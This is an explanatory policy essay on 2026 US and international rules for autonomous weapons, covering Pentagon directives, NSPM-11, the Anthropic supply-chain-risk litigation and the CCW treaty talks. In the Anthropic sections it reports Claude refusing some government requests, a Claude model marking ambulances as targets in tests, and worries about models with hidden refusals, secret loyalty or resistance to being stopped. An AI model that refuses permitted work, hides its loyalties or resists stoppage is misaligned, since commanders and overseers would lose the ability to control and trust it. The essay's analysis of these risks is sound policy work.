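Monitoring weapons in use could reveal rare failures that the tests missed. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials from three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample was small, some projects were at an early stage and not all of them were weapons. Because the GAO was comparing the projects with the Pentagon's responsible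 AI guidelines, the survey does not show that anyone broke the directive. It is still worrying that these officials did not know, because an army that accepts some risk when it approves a weapon needs to find out how often the weapon fails.

### What changed in 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its doctrine on how the armed forces choose targets. It did not publish the document, but Bloomberg obtained it, and NDTV carried the report. The doctrine says that in current systems a human in the loop initiates actions. It also describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and suggests that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems.

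This forecast appears in a chapter on the future of targeting and does not approve any weapon. The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight, and it calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide them. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That may be current practice, but the directive does not require it.

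On 5 June President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which directs security agencies to adopt AI faster and sets terms for AI suppliers. It requires the AI to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor how it operates and what it produces, and correct it when needed. The AI must also be "steerable", meaning that people can shape its internal behavior so that it pursues the objectives they give it.

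Steerability resembles Russell's standard model, in which machines are built to pursue a specified objective. Controllability is closer to an off switch, but the memorandum does not state when people must be able to make a correction. Almost any drone is controllable if fixing its software after a bad strike is enough, but a drone without a radio link is not if people must be able to correct it during an attack.

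The memorandum ordered the Pentagon to revise Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by about 3 September, and to review it every year. No revised text appears to be public as of early December 2026, so nobody outside government can say how a revised version would apply these definitions. The Pentagon must tell Congress about any change within 30 days, so some members may know more.

Jack Shanahan, a former head of the Pentagon's AI centre, said that 90 days was enough to make modest changes but not to do a sweeping overhaul properly. In Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, he called speed without proper testing "a catastrophe waiting to happen". Horowitz saw more continuity than change in the memorandum.

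A memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September also pushes for speed. It asks for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of lawyers receiving the information they need. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that the memo tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, and requires a signed explanation for any refusal. Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Fast approval makes sense for weapons that shoot down drones, since people can also die because of delays. But if officials must justify only their refusals, they have a reason to approve doubtful weapons.

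The planned Autonomous Warfare Command adds to the pressure to move quickly. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a Pentagon memo of 30 November gives the command the task of building uncrewed systems rapidly. Hegseth had said in January that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, the same reasoning leads teams to cut safety.

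In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved legislation that would write the review process into law. It would also require autonomous weapons to allow for human supervision, include a way to intervene or stop an attack, and keep records of how they select targets, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). Read strictly, these requirements might rule out drones that nobody can communicate with after launch. The committee would give the Pentagon's operational testing office a larger role, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

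The committee's text is not law. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* reports that in July, Senate Democrats blocked the defense bill that contains the text, in protest at the war with Iran. Congress had not passed a final bill by mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

### How Britain compares

Britain's Ministry of Defence updated its AI rules, JSP 936, in November 2024. The Cove summarises their standard as "appropriate human oversight". In its wider policy, the ministry also promises meaningful human control.

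The British term "oversight" suggests that someone monitors the weapon as it operates, while an American officer could exercise the required "judgment" before launch. A radar-hunting munition that nobody can watch therefore seems easier to accept under the American wording. But British officials could decide that the "appropriate" level of oversight for a particular weapon is very low, so the two countries could well approve the same munition.

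Britain and the United States differ more clearly in the legal basis for their weapons reviews. Britain has ratified the 1977 protocol, so it has a treaty obligation to review new weapons. The Pentagon requires reviews under its own policy, which it can change.

### A workable discipline, or permission with paperwork?

Supporters of the American system say it makes developers answer the right questions in a usable order. The revised directive added no major new limits, but Breaking Defense reported in 2023 that advocates and experts welcomed its flow chart and its new working group, which advises on whether a weapon needs senior review.

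Critics consider that a weakness. Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, wrote that the revision seemed designed to make autonomous weapons easier to field. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

The text requires named officials to approve a weapon twice and gives them specific grounds for refusing. As of 2019, however, no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review, according to a Congressional Research Service report cited by Human Rights Watch. In 2023 the Pentagon told DefenseScoop that it could not comment on reviews of particular weapons. Developers may have proposed no weapons that required the review, or officials may have turned them down or approved some in secret.

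As of July 2026, Just Security knew of no reports that the United States had deployed a fully autonomous weapon for attack. That is mildly reassuring, but the review process may not be the reason. Congress is better placed to find out, because the Pentagon must report to it every year until 2029 on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. If those reports listed only approvals and waivers, the critics would have a strong case. If they showed that officials had rejected a weapon or sent one back for more tests, that would support the view that the reviews are a real check.

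## May the maker of an AI model limit its military use?

A company that builds an AI model can also restrict how an army uses it by refusing to sell it for some purposes. In early 2026 Anthropic, the maker of Claude, refused to let the US military use its models for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. One federal court has since ruled against the Pentagon and another in its favor.

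The dispute is partly about which humans should control military AI. A supplier has a good case for declining to sell a model for a job it considers the model unfit to do, but a much weaker case for controlling a system that soldiers already depend on.

### From a contract to a ban

The best record of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always contained the two exclusions. The Pentagon still gave the company a Top Secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

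That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy in a memo telling officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

Anthropic gave different reasons for each exclusion. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. Better models could remove that objection, but they would strengthen the company's objection to surveillance, which was that AI makes possible things existing law was not written to address.

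Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but said no vendor would hold a veto over the Pentagon, and he gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

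Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even on civilian work. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed this. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research, emailed Amodei to say they were "very close" to a deal.

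### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and struck them down in August. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation under the other law. The court described the harm to Anthropic as a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

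| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the law covers | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Does it require a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Did the Pentagon punish Anthropic for its public statements? | Yes | No, it acted because of a contract dispute |
| Did it have to hear Anthropic first? | Yes | No, a hearing afterwards was enough |
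| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

Lin's ruling does not require the Pentagon to buy Claude or accept Anthropic's terms. The Pentagon may choose another supplier and lawfully end its contracts, but in her view it may not punish a company for criticising it. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reports that Michael wrote in early September that Anthropic "is still a designated Supply Chain Risk". The second designation was still in force, although his statement sounded like defiance of the court.

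The courts also disagreed about how much control Anthropic has over Claude. Lin found that once a model is on the Pentagon's systems, the company cannot alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. The government had first warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. It later dropped that claim and argued instead that the company might deliver a subverted new version.

MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the court's majority as saying that Anthropic was "willing and able" to enforce its restrictions by training Claude to refuse, so a critical defence system might "fail to engage". Claude had already refused some requests from government users. Lin describes a case at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem.

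Both courts could be right about the technology, because a company that cannot change a model after delivery can still train the next one differently. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it, which should reveal frequent refusals but may miss rare ones. Every supplier's models carry this risk, however, and the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier in itself than other "black box" models.

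On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive.

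Michael has not softened his position. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him telling CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. The claim about weapons development is hard to reconcile with RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), which reports that the company had permitted it. He may have been referring to other terms.

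### What the other companies accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon late on 27 February (Liang, 2026, *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk*). Its terms look surprisingly strict. In July, OpenAI said its contracts prohibit using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons or for "high-stakes automated decisions" (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*).

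It is unclear why the Pentagon accepted these exclusions from OpenAI after banning Anthropic over two similar ones. OpenAI's exclusions may forbid only what law or Pentagon policy already forbids, which would make them compatible with "any lawful use" but would also mean that they weaken whenever the policy does. Or Anthropic's public criticism may have annoyed officials more than its terms did, as Lin concluded. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff, though as a competitor he is not a neutral judge. The exact wording of the contract would help to settle the question.

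Less is known about the contracts of Google and xAI, which also supply the Pentagon. Hegseth's January memo covers every AI contract, so both companies presumably had to accept "any lawful use". In February, he told Anthropic that no other vendor had raised its concerns. Even so, the two companies' contracts may contain exceptions like OpenAI's.

### Who answers for a war?

The government mainly argues that people whom voters can remove should decide how a country fights. Congress can forbid a weapon and courts can try an officer, but nobody elected Amodei. On this view, Congress can impose a wise limit on every supplier, and soldiers should not be bound by a company's foolish one. AFPI, a think tank that filed the only outside brief supporting the government in Washington, accepts that a company may decline military business but objects to a company becoming part of military systems while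 keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

Limits on use also pose a practical problem, because somebody has to interpret them, possibly in the middle of a battle. It can be unclear, for example, whether a particular drone counts as autonomous. Michael told the California court that Anthropic's leaders had suggested the Pentagon could call them "in real time" for an exception to a red line. If his account is accurate, this is the best evidence for the government's side, because a commander under missile attack cannot wait for a company's permission. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

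The Pentagon also had reason to worry because an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection, and there is no sign that it tried to interfere. Still, an officer planning the next operation might reasonably wonder whether Claude would be available.

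Trump's June memorandum on AI and national security, NSPM-11, turns this argument into contract terms. According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), agencies must use clauses that ensure no company can prevent the use of an AI system, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies.

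It makes sense to ban suppliers from keeping a remote off switch for any system that troops rely on. Lin found that Anthropic had no such switch. It is less clear whether the clauses also cover a model that its maker has trained to refuse certain tasks. If they do, they could cover a refusal to plan an attack on a hospital, even though the Pentagon should want a model to refuse that.

### What a supplier knows

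Anthropic can reply that it never asked to run a war. It limited the use of its product, much as a manufacturer might sell an engine for cargo planes but not for fighters, without seeking to command the air force. Amodei said publicly that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. The company also stated its limits in advance and offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

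A maker also knows things about its model that a buyer does not, such as how it was trained and where it failed in internal tests. Anthropic's doubts about reliability seem well founded, since a later Claude model marked ambulances as targets in the Vals AI tests. In July, the government's lawyers argued that AI models are too "enormous and opaque" for the Pentagon to evaluate like hardware (Huamani, 2026, *Judge*). They meant that the Pentagon has to be able to trust its supplier. But if the Pentagon cannot find a model's weaknesses by itself, it has more reason to want a supplier that points them out.

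The law may also permit too much. Allowing "any lawful use" rules out only what the law prohibits. The Pentagon's policy does not require a person to approve each attack, and the Pentagon can change that policy.

Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, objected that the majority's reading would let the government designate as a supply-chain risk any contractor that openly enforces a limit officials dislike. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* gives the example of a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay, an ordinary power that might make it a supply-chain risk under the ruling. A company that fears such treatment has a reason not to voice doubts about its product, which would be bad for soldiers too.

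Anthropic's position also has weaknesses. The company's technical knowledge is a good reason to listen to it about reliability, but gives it no special authority on how much surveillance a democracy should allow. Its refusal did little to keep AI out of autonomous weapons, since the Pentagon reached a deal with a competitor within hours. Anthropic also could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it would have had to trust the Pentagon to keep even a signed promise.

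Both sides accept that Anthropic may decline to sell and that the Pentagon may buy elsewhere. The Pentagon could reasonably have stopped there. Excluding Anthropic from other contractors' military work as well requires a better reason than the company's refusal to sell for two uses.

### Whom should the model obey?

Contracts bind people, but a model also needs some way to handle conflicts between its user, its maker and the law. Suppose a commander tells a model to choose targets in a town for drones that will attack without further approval. The maker has trained it to refuse such work, and the law arguably allows the attack. What the model does depends on whose instructions take precedence:

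| Who comes first | Protects against | Fails if |
|---|---|---|
| The user | A supplier that interferes in a war | The commander orders a massacre or a coup |
| The maker | Users who misuse the model or trust it too much | The maker is mistaken, or trains the model to serve its own interests |
| The law, as the model interprets it | Illegal orders from either | The model misreads the law, or the law is silent |

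One compromise is for the model to act only if the commander orders it to and neither the maker's rules nor the model's reading of the law forbids the action. Suppose each of these two checks blocks 80% of unlawful orders and mistakenly blocks 2% of lawful ones. If the checks work independently, 4% of unlawful orders get through and the model refuses about 4% of lawful ones. Refusing a lawful order does little harm in a planned strike, because a person can review the refusal and use other means, but it could lead to the loss of a ship if the model controls the gun defending it against missiles.

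But the checks would probably not be independent, since the same company trains the model to follow both. If they always failed together, 20% of unlawful orders would pass both. A legal check by someone outside the company would therefore add more protection than a second rule trained into the same model.

The order of precedence can also differ between starting an attack and stopping one. Any authorised commander should be able to stop a system, even if its maker's rules or its own reading of the law would have it continue, because loss of control is most dangerous when a machine resists being stopped. Refusing to start is more acceptable if the maker has declared the refusal and the army has tested for it, since officers can then plan around it as they would a gun's range. The training that makes a model openly decline a task could also produce hidden refusals or secret loyalty to someone,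 so the Pentagon has good reason to look for undeclared behaviour in every supplier's models, including those of companies that accepted all its terms.

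## Can states agree on limits and check that they are kept?

The Pentagon replaced Anthropic within hours, since the company's refusal did not bind other companies. A treaty could bind every company in the states that join it. In November 2026 the 128 members of the CCW agreed to spend two years drawing up an international text on autonomous weapons, but they left open whether it would be legally binding. Either way, compliance would be hard to check, because a software change that is invisible from outside can make a drone autonomous.

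### A treaty in two parts

Most supporters of new rules want a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and restricts how armies use the rest. The plan is popular partly because it leaves open which weapons to ban.

The expert group's draft *Rolling Text* (December 2025) would ban weapons that nobody can use in line with humanitarian law. States could not make, buy, stockpile or transfer them, except for the few they needed for training and for developing countermeasures. The ban might cover almost nothing, because nearly every weapon has some lawful use, even if only against warships at sea with no civilians nearby. A manufacturer could therefore argue that its drone is restricted rather than banned.

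The Red Cross still wants the two further bans it proposed in 2021. One would cover weapons with unpredictable effects, and the other, repeated in ICRC (2026), would cover weapons that target people. A drone that hunts soldiers in an uninhabited desert might be legal under the draft but not under the Red Cross plan. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the Red Cross, said in NPR's *Killer robots: U.N. talks fall short of hopes for legally binding rules* (2026) that letting an algorithm make life-and-death decisions crosses a moral line, and that better technology cannot fix this.

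The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots wants much the same bans, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Campaigners also fear that these weapons will spread to criminals and armed groups, and that nobody will be held responsible for unlawful killings.

### What the experts agreed in September

The report that the CCW's expert group adopted on 4 September 2026 keeps the two-part structure. It requires "control and human judgment" so that attacks comply with the law of war. Earlier drafts had "human judgement and control". The change of order was deliberate, and "human" no longer describes "control". The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) recounts that in March the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". According to a United Nations transcript, Greece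 preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control.

What the report leaves out may matter more than the word order. At the start of the final week, the draft's paragraph on control had four main components, which Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) lists:

- A responsible chain of command oversees the weapon.
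- Commanders limit its targets, area, duration, scale and number of attacks.
- Only a human can change its targets or the limits of its mission.
- Somebody can deactivate it.

The text lost several provisions during the week. RBC-Ukraine's *Россия не сняла возражений* (2026) reports that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours on amendments and removed a requirement that a person check AI-selected targets before a strike. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), the final version also omits earlier references to ethics, to the design and development of weapons, and to whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable.

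At a preparatory meeting the following week, covered in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript, France pointed out another gap in the adopted text, which does not limit a weapon's ability to change the parameters of its own mission. Of all the provisions discussed, such a limit came closest to addressing Russell's worry about machines that escape correction. Armies would also have given up little by accepting it, since today's drones mostly cannot rewrite their missions.

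States already interpret the remaining words differently. Italy said that people may exercise control directly or indirectly. Türkiye stated for the record that the words create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. Under that reading, an officer who sends a munition to search for radars for nine hours could claim to be exercising control the whole time.

A Lieber Institute article concludes that the report does little more than repeat existing humanitarian law. That is a fair description of its rules, but its shared definition of an autonomous weapon is new, and states had failed to agree on one for a decade.

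### Two years to elaborate something

In October 2026, 163 states in the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted for a resolution calling for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* reports that the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among the nine that abstained. A similar resolution had received 156 votes in the committee a year earlier.

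The vote somewhat overstates support for a treaty, because General Assembly resolutions are not binding and a state can vote for one without committing itself to a treaty. By September, 76 states had backed moving to treaty negotiations, and about 100 supported binding rules in November. Still, support has grown. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots: Military Powers Stymie Ban* (2021) counted only 40 countries calling for new law five years earlier.

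In the CCW, unlike in the General Assembly, a single member can block a decision. Russia blocked the agenda on 16 November, the first day of the review conference, by objecting to the presence of observers such as the European Union and campaign groups. Without an agenda, states held much of the week's talks behind closed doors. Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its drones in Ukraine.

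Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to agree on a treaty within a year. The United States proposed five years of talks on voluntary guidelines. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch replied that states can negotiate a whole treaty in 15 months.

On 21 November, delegates gave the expert group two years to elaborate an instrument by consensus and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol, Anews reports. The conference chose a weaker verb than "negotiate" because some delegations had objected to that word, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

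Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" because a binding treaty remains possible. The Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. The words "by consensus" probably matter more than the verb, because they allow Russia or the United States to block a binding text in 2028, as they could in 2026.

Accounts differ on who was responsible for the weak result. In HeadTopics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*, one diplomat told the news agency AFP that only one delegation actively opposed negotiations. In the same report, the Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "nobody's innocent", suggesting that other countries were behind Russia. Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had negotiated in bad faith while the Americans looked for a compromise. This may only mean that the United States could be polite because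 Russia's objections also served American aims.

### Why the powerful states hold back

The United States argues that humanitarian law already requires human judgment wherever it matters, and that people remain accountable for every attack. It also objects to a single standard of control for every weapon, arguing that fixed standards would put its forces at a disadvantage against enemies who ignore them. In 2025, a Pentagon spokesperson said autonomous weapons might endanger civilians less than other weapons do, Dawn reported.

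A treaty could set separate rules for different weapons instead of a single standard. It could also settle what existing law requires of someone who launches a weapon without knowing which object it will hit. States and lawyers disagree about this, so the claim that existing law is enough is weak.

Russia similarly told the September meeting that it saw no convincing reason for new restrictions, that autonomous weapons could serve humanitarian law, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. But a rule would not restrain any state if each could define compliance for itself. Russia also wants the talks to stay in the CCW, where it has a veto.

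China says it supports a binding treaty "when conditions are ripe", a claim that is hard to disprove. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), China would ban only weapons that meet all five of these criteria: they are lethal, leave no room for human intervention, are impossible to stop, have indiscriminate effects, and evolve beyond human control.

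Almost no weapon meets all five criteria in China's definition. Ukraine recovered Russian V2U drones that had no modem. These drones were lethal, and nobody could intervene or recall them after launch. It is debatable whether their effects were indiscriminate. But there is no evidence that their software evolved, so China's ban would not cover them. The definition mainly describes weapons that no sensible army would want, and leaves China free to build the others. China says it is balancing humanitarian principles with legitimate security needs.

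India worries that a treaty would stigmatise useful technology, and notes that states face different threats.

European governments are divided. Austria wants a treaty soon because it expects different national interpretations to weaken the law. Switzerland would accept a mix of binding and voluntary rules. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* reports that in September 2025 France and Germany joined 40 other states in declaring the draft ready for negotiation, while Britain did not. Britain says it wants to preserve the consensus reached so far.

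The Guardian's account of the November conference, as summarised in Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, lists France, Germany, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye among the opponents of binding law. The inclusion of France and Germany is hard to reconcile with the 2025 declaration, and with France's statement two months before the conference that it could accept a mandate to negotiate. Perhaps both countries were willing to negotiate a treaty but preferred a voluntary agreement to no agreement.

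### What Trump and Xi agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the same week. Voice of America reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. None of the written statements released after the talks includes this agreement. In Geneva, American diplomats mentioned that the leaders had discussed human control but still would not commit to a binding treaty.

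Bessent's description refers to "major military actions", which neither government has defined. If the phrase covers each of the 1,000 or more American strikes on the first day of the Iran war, a person must be involved in every one, but if it covers only the war itself, the president's order to start it is enough. "Involved" is also vague, because it includes an officer who approves a name after 20 seconds.

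A narrower and clearer understanding came earlier, in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement, which both governments published, isn't a treaty and includes no inspections. But each side can tell what it forbids, and neither had much wish to let a machine launch its missiles. It covers the decision but not the software that warns of an attack, which can influence the person deciding. Petrov kept control of his decision in 1983 only because he doubted his computer's warning.

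These understandings may still be a useful start. A written definition of "major", even a poor one, would give each government something specific to ask the other about.

### Why inspectors can't just look at the drone

Inspectors can count missile silos, but counting drones would reveal little about how armies use them. Suppose an army has 1,000 drones, each with a camera, a radio and a small computer. Pilots choose the targets, so the drones are not autonomous. If technicians installed target-finding software overnight, all 1,000 could find and attack targets without pilots the next morning, but they would look the same as before.

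The expert group's definition has this problem too, because it covers any weapon "capable of" selecting and attacking targets on its own. If "capable" refers only to the software installed today, an army can change whether a weapon is covered by installing different software. If it includes software that an army could install, the definition covers almost every armed drone with a camera and a decent computer, which few states would accept.

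Inspecting a weapon's software would help only until the inspectors left, because a state could then change the code. Armies would also resist inspection, since an enemy who learned how a drone recognises tanks could build better decoys. Türkiye has said that nothing in the September report should require states to share source code or training data. For now, compliance would depend mainly on each state's own weapons reviews, which China and other major powers largely keep secret.

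Hardware gives some clues, such as a missing radio. A treaty could require a working link to an operator on any drone that attacks people, and investigators could look for one in the wreckage. But an army could meet the rule by fitting a cheap radio that nobody uses.

### A sealed record of each attack

The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a different approach in 2013. Instead of proving that a weapon cannot act alone, an army would keep evidence that a person controlled each attack, and show it only if somebody challenged the attack. A version of their idea could work like this:

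1. Before a drone hits its target, the operator's station records the picture on the screen, the target chosen, the time and the operator's command.
2. A computer turns the record into a hash, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters even one character of the record.
3. The army keeps the record secret but immediately sends the hash to an international body.
4. If investigators later question the strike, the army gives them the record. They compute the hash again and compare it with the one on file.

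The hashes need little storage. A common type of hash takes up 32 bytes, so one for each of the 4 million drones that Ukraine made in 2025 would fit in 128 megabytes.

A matching hash proves that nobody changed the record after sealing it, but not that the record was true. A false record is hardest to make for a drone with no radio link. If the drone picks its own target and the army has to seal the choice before impact, the army can only guess what to write, and some of the guesses will not match the wreckage. Faking the record is easier for a drone with a link, because the drone can report the target it has picked and a program can add a false human approval.

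An army could also leave forbidden attacks out of the records. Suppose it makes 10,000 attacks and omits 5% of them. If outsiders independently document a random 200 of the attacks, about ten will have no recorded hash, and the chance of finding no omitted attacks is less than one in 20,000. If the army omits only 0.5%, the outsiders still have a 63% chance of finding at least one. But they have to know who launched each drone, which is difficult where both sides fly similar models, and they can't easily reach the sites of strikes behind the front.

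If a treaty allows a weapon to search for targets on its own, the army could make a sealed record at launch of the search area, the time limit and the category of target. Investigators would then need only the place and time of the explosion to detect a drone that had left its area or exceeded its time limit.

No army has agreed to any of this. The final version dropped the September draft's provision on traceability, which was the one most relevant to such records. The US Senate committee's bill would require autonomous weapons to record how they select targets, so some of the evidence may eventually exist, even if other countries are not allowed to see it.

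### What happened with lasers and landmines

In 1995, members of the CCW banned lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, before armies came to rely on them. Armies kept their laser rangefinders, even though these can injure eyes by accident. The ban has no inspections, yet no army is known to have used blinding lasers widely since.

The laser ban, which campaigners often cite as a success, was an easy case. Soldiers had other ways to disable an enemy, so they lost little by giving up the lasers. Autonomous guidance solves an urgent problem for armies that face jamming, and they are already using it. Whether a weapon falls under the laser ban also depends on what its designers intended, whereas the expert group has chosen to define autonomous weapons by what they can do.

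Landmines are a closer comparison, because armies already had millions of them and found them useful. In 1996 CCW members could agree only to restrict anti-personnel mines. Canada then invited willing states to negotiate a complete ban outside the convention, and they signed it 14 months later. More than 160 states eventually joined, and they have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. Another group of states banned cluster munitions in the same way in 2008.

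Some campaigners want to negotiate rules for autonomous weapons outside the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, quotes Magnus Løvold of the Lex International Fund, who called the CCW a "dysfunctional consensus process". South Africa wants a treaty and India is in no hurry for one, but both warn that separate talks would produce competing rules.

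A treaty negotiated outside the CCW would probably not include the United States, Russia or China, which never joined the mine ban either. But the CCW talks have not bound them so far. An independent treaty would at least cover the states that want it, and the CCW talks could continue alongside it. The seven states that asked for a treaty within a year would presumably have to lead the effort.

### Would only the law-abiding comply?

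Critics object that a ban would disarm the countries that keep their promises and give the others an advantage. The mine ban offers recent evidence for this. Russia, which never joined, has laid huge numbers of mines in Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland had all left the treaty by early 2026 because they feared a Russian attack.

Supporters reply that the ban still changed behaviour. The legal trade in anti-personnel mines almost stopped, and the United States avoided using them for many years without joining, although it supplied some to Ukraine in 2024. Before the ban, many armies kept and sold mines they had no pressing need for. A treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise discourage companies from advertising drones that hunt people, and armies from training with them. An army that had never trained with such drones would also have more reason to distrust them in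 a crisis.

Limits on production would help less than they did with mines. A state needs factories and months to replace destroyed mines, but it can restore deleted targeting software from a copy in minutes. Production limits would work only for weapons that look different from permitted ones, and the main practical advantage of a ban by size is that the banned weapons would look different.

Enemies sometimes keep a rule because each fears retaliation. Many states that accepted the 1925 ban on gas warfare reserved the right to reply in kind, and European armies hardly used gas against each other in the Second World War. If one side broke a ban on autonomous weapons, the other should find it easy to retaliate by installing its own software. But a violation would be harder to detect than a gas attack, because the victims of a drone strike cannot tell whether a person or software chose the target.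 A threat to retaliate has little force if nobody can establish that the other side broke the rule, so the sealed records may matter more to this treaty than inspections did to the ban on lasers.

The objection is strongest against a complete ban, under which a country like Ukraine would lose drones to jamming that its enemy's drones could fly through. It is much weaker against limits on search area and time, because a drone can stay within those limits without a radio link. It also has little force against a ban on weapons that hunt individual people in cities, because a law-abiding army could rarely use them and would give up very little by promising not to build them.
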